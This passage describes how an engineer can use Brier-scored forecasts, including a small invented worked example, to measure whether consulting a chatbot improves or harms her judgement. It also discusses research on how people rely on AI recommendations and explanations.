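The engineer can avoid relying on anyone's opinion by forecasting events whose outcomes she will learn within a few weeks. She writes down her probability for an event before consulting the chatbot, asks the chatbot for its own probability, and then writes a revised one. Once she knows the outcome, she gives each forecast a Brier score, (forecast − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25.

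| Event | Her first forecast | Chatbot's forecast | Her revised forecast | Did it happen? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A borrowed recorder picks up weevils | 60% | 90% | 80% | No |
| Two of five grain stores agree to a trial | 30% | 70% | 50% | No |
| The parts cost less than $40 | 60% | 90% | 80% | Yes |
| The old harvest records are legible | 50% | 40% | 50% | Yes |
| **Average score** | **0.215** | **0.418** | **0.295** | |

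Her average first score measures her own judgement, and the difference between her first and revised scores measures how much listening to the chatbot helped or hurt. In this invented example, listening made her forecasts worse. But if the recorder had picked up weevils, her first forecasts would have averaged 0.165 and her revised ones 0.145, so listening would have seemed to help. Four events are far too few, because if scores vary this much, she would need more than a hundred to be reasonably sure of a true difference of 0.05 between herself and the chatbot. A laboratory or a class might therefore do better to pool its forecasts.

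She should choose events whose results she will learn even if she drops the project. Otherwise she will never score the forecasts that led her to give up. Over a year, she can check whether her first forecasts are becoming more accurate. If they are only becoming more like the chatbot's, she is probably absorbing its bias, as people did with the faces. She can also measure her consistency by rating an old idea again without looking at her earlier score.

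Writing a forecast first may not be enough to improve the engineer's judgement. Trattner cites work by Buçinca and colleagues in which people relied less on an AI's wrong answers when they had to make their own judgement first. But Trattner also describes experiments by Gajos and Mamykina in which people judged the nutrients in meals. Those who then saw an AI's recommendation and explanation learned no more than those who were told only whether they were right. People did learn from the AI's explanations when it gave no recommendation. The engineer might therefore learn more by asking the chatbot what could make the microphone succeed or fail, writing her forecast, and only then asking for its verdict.
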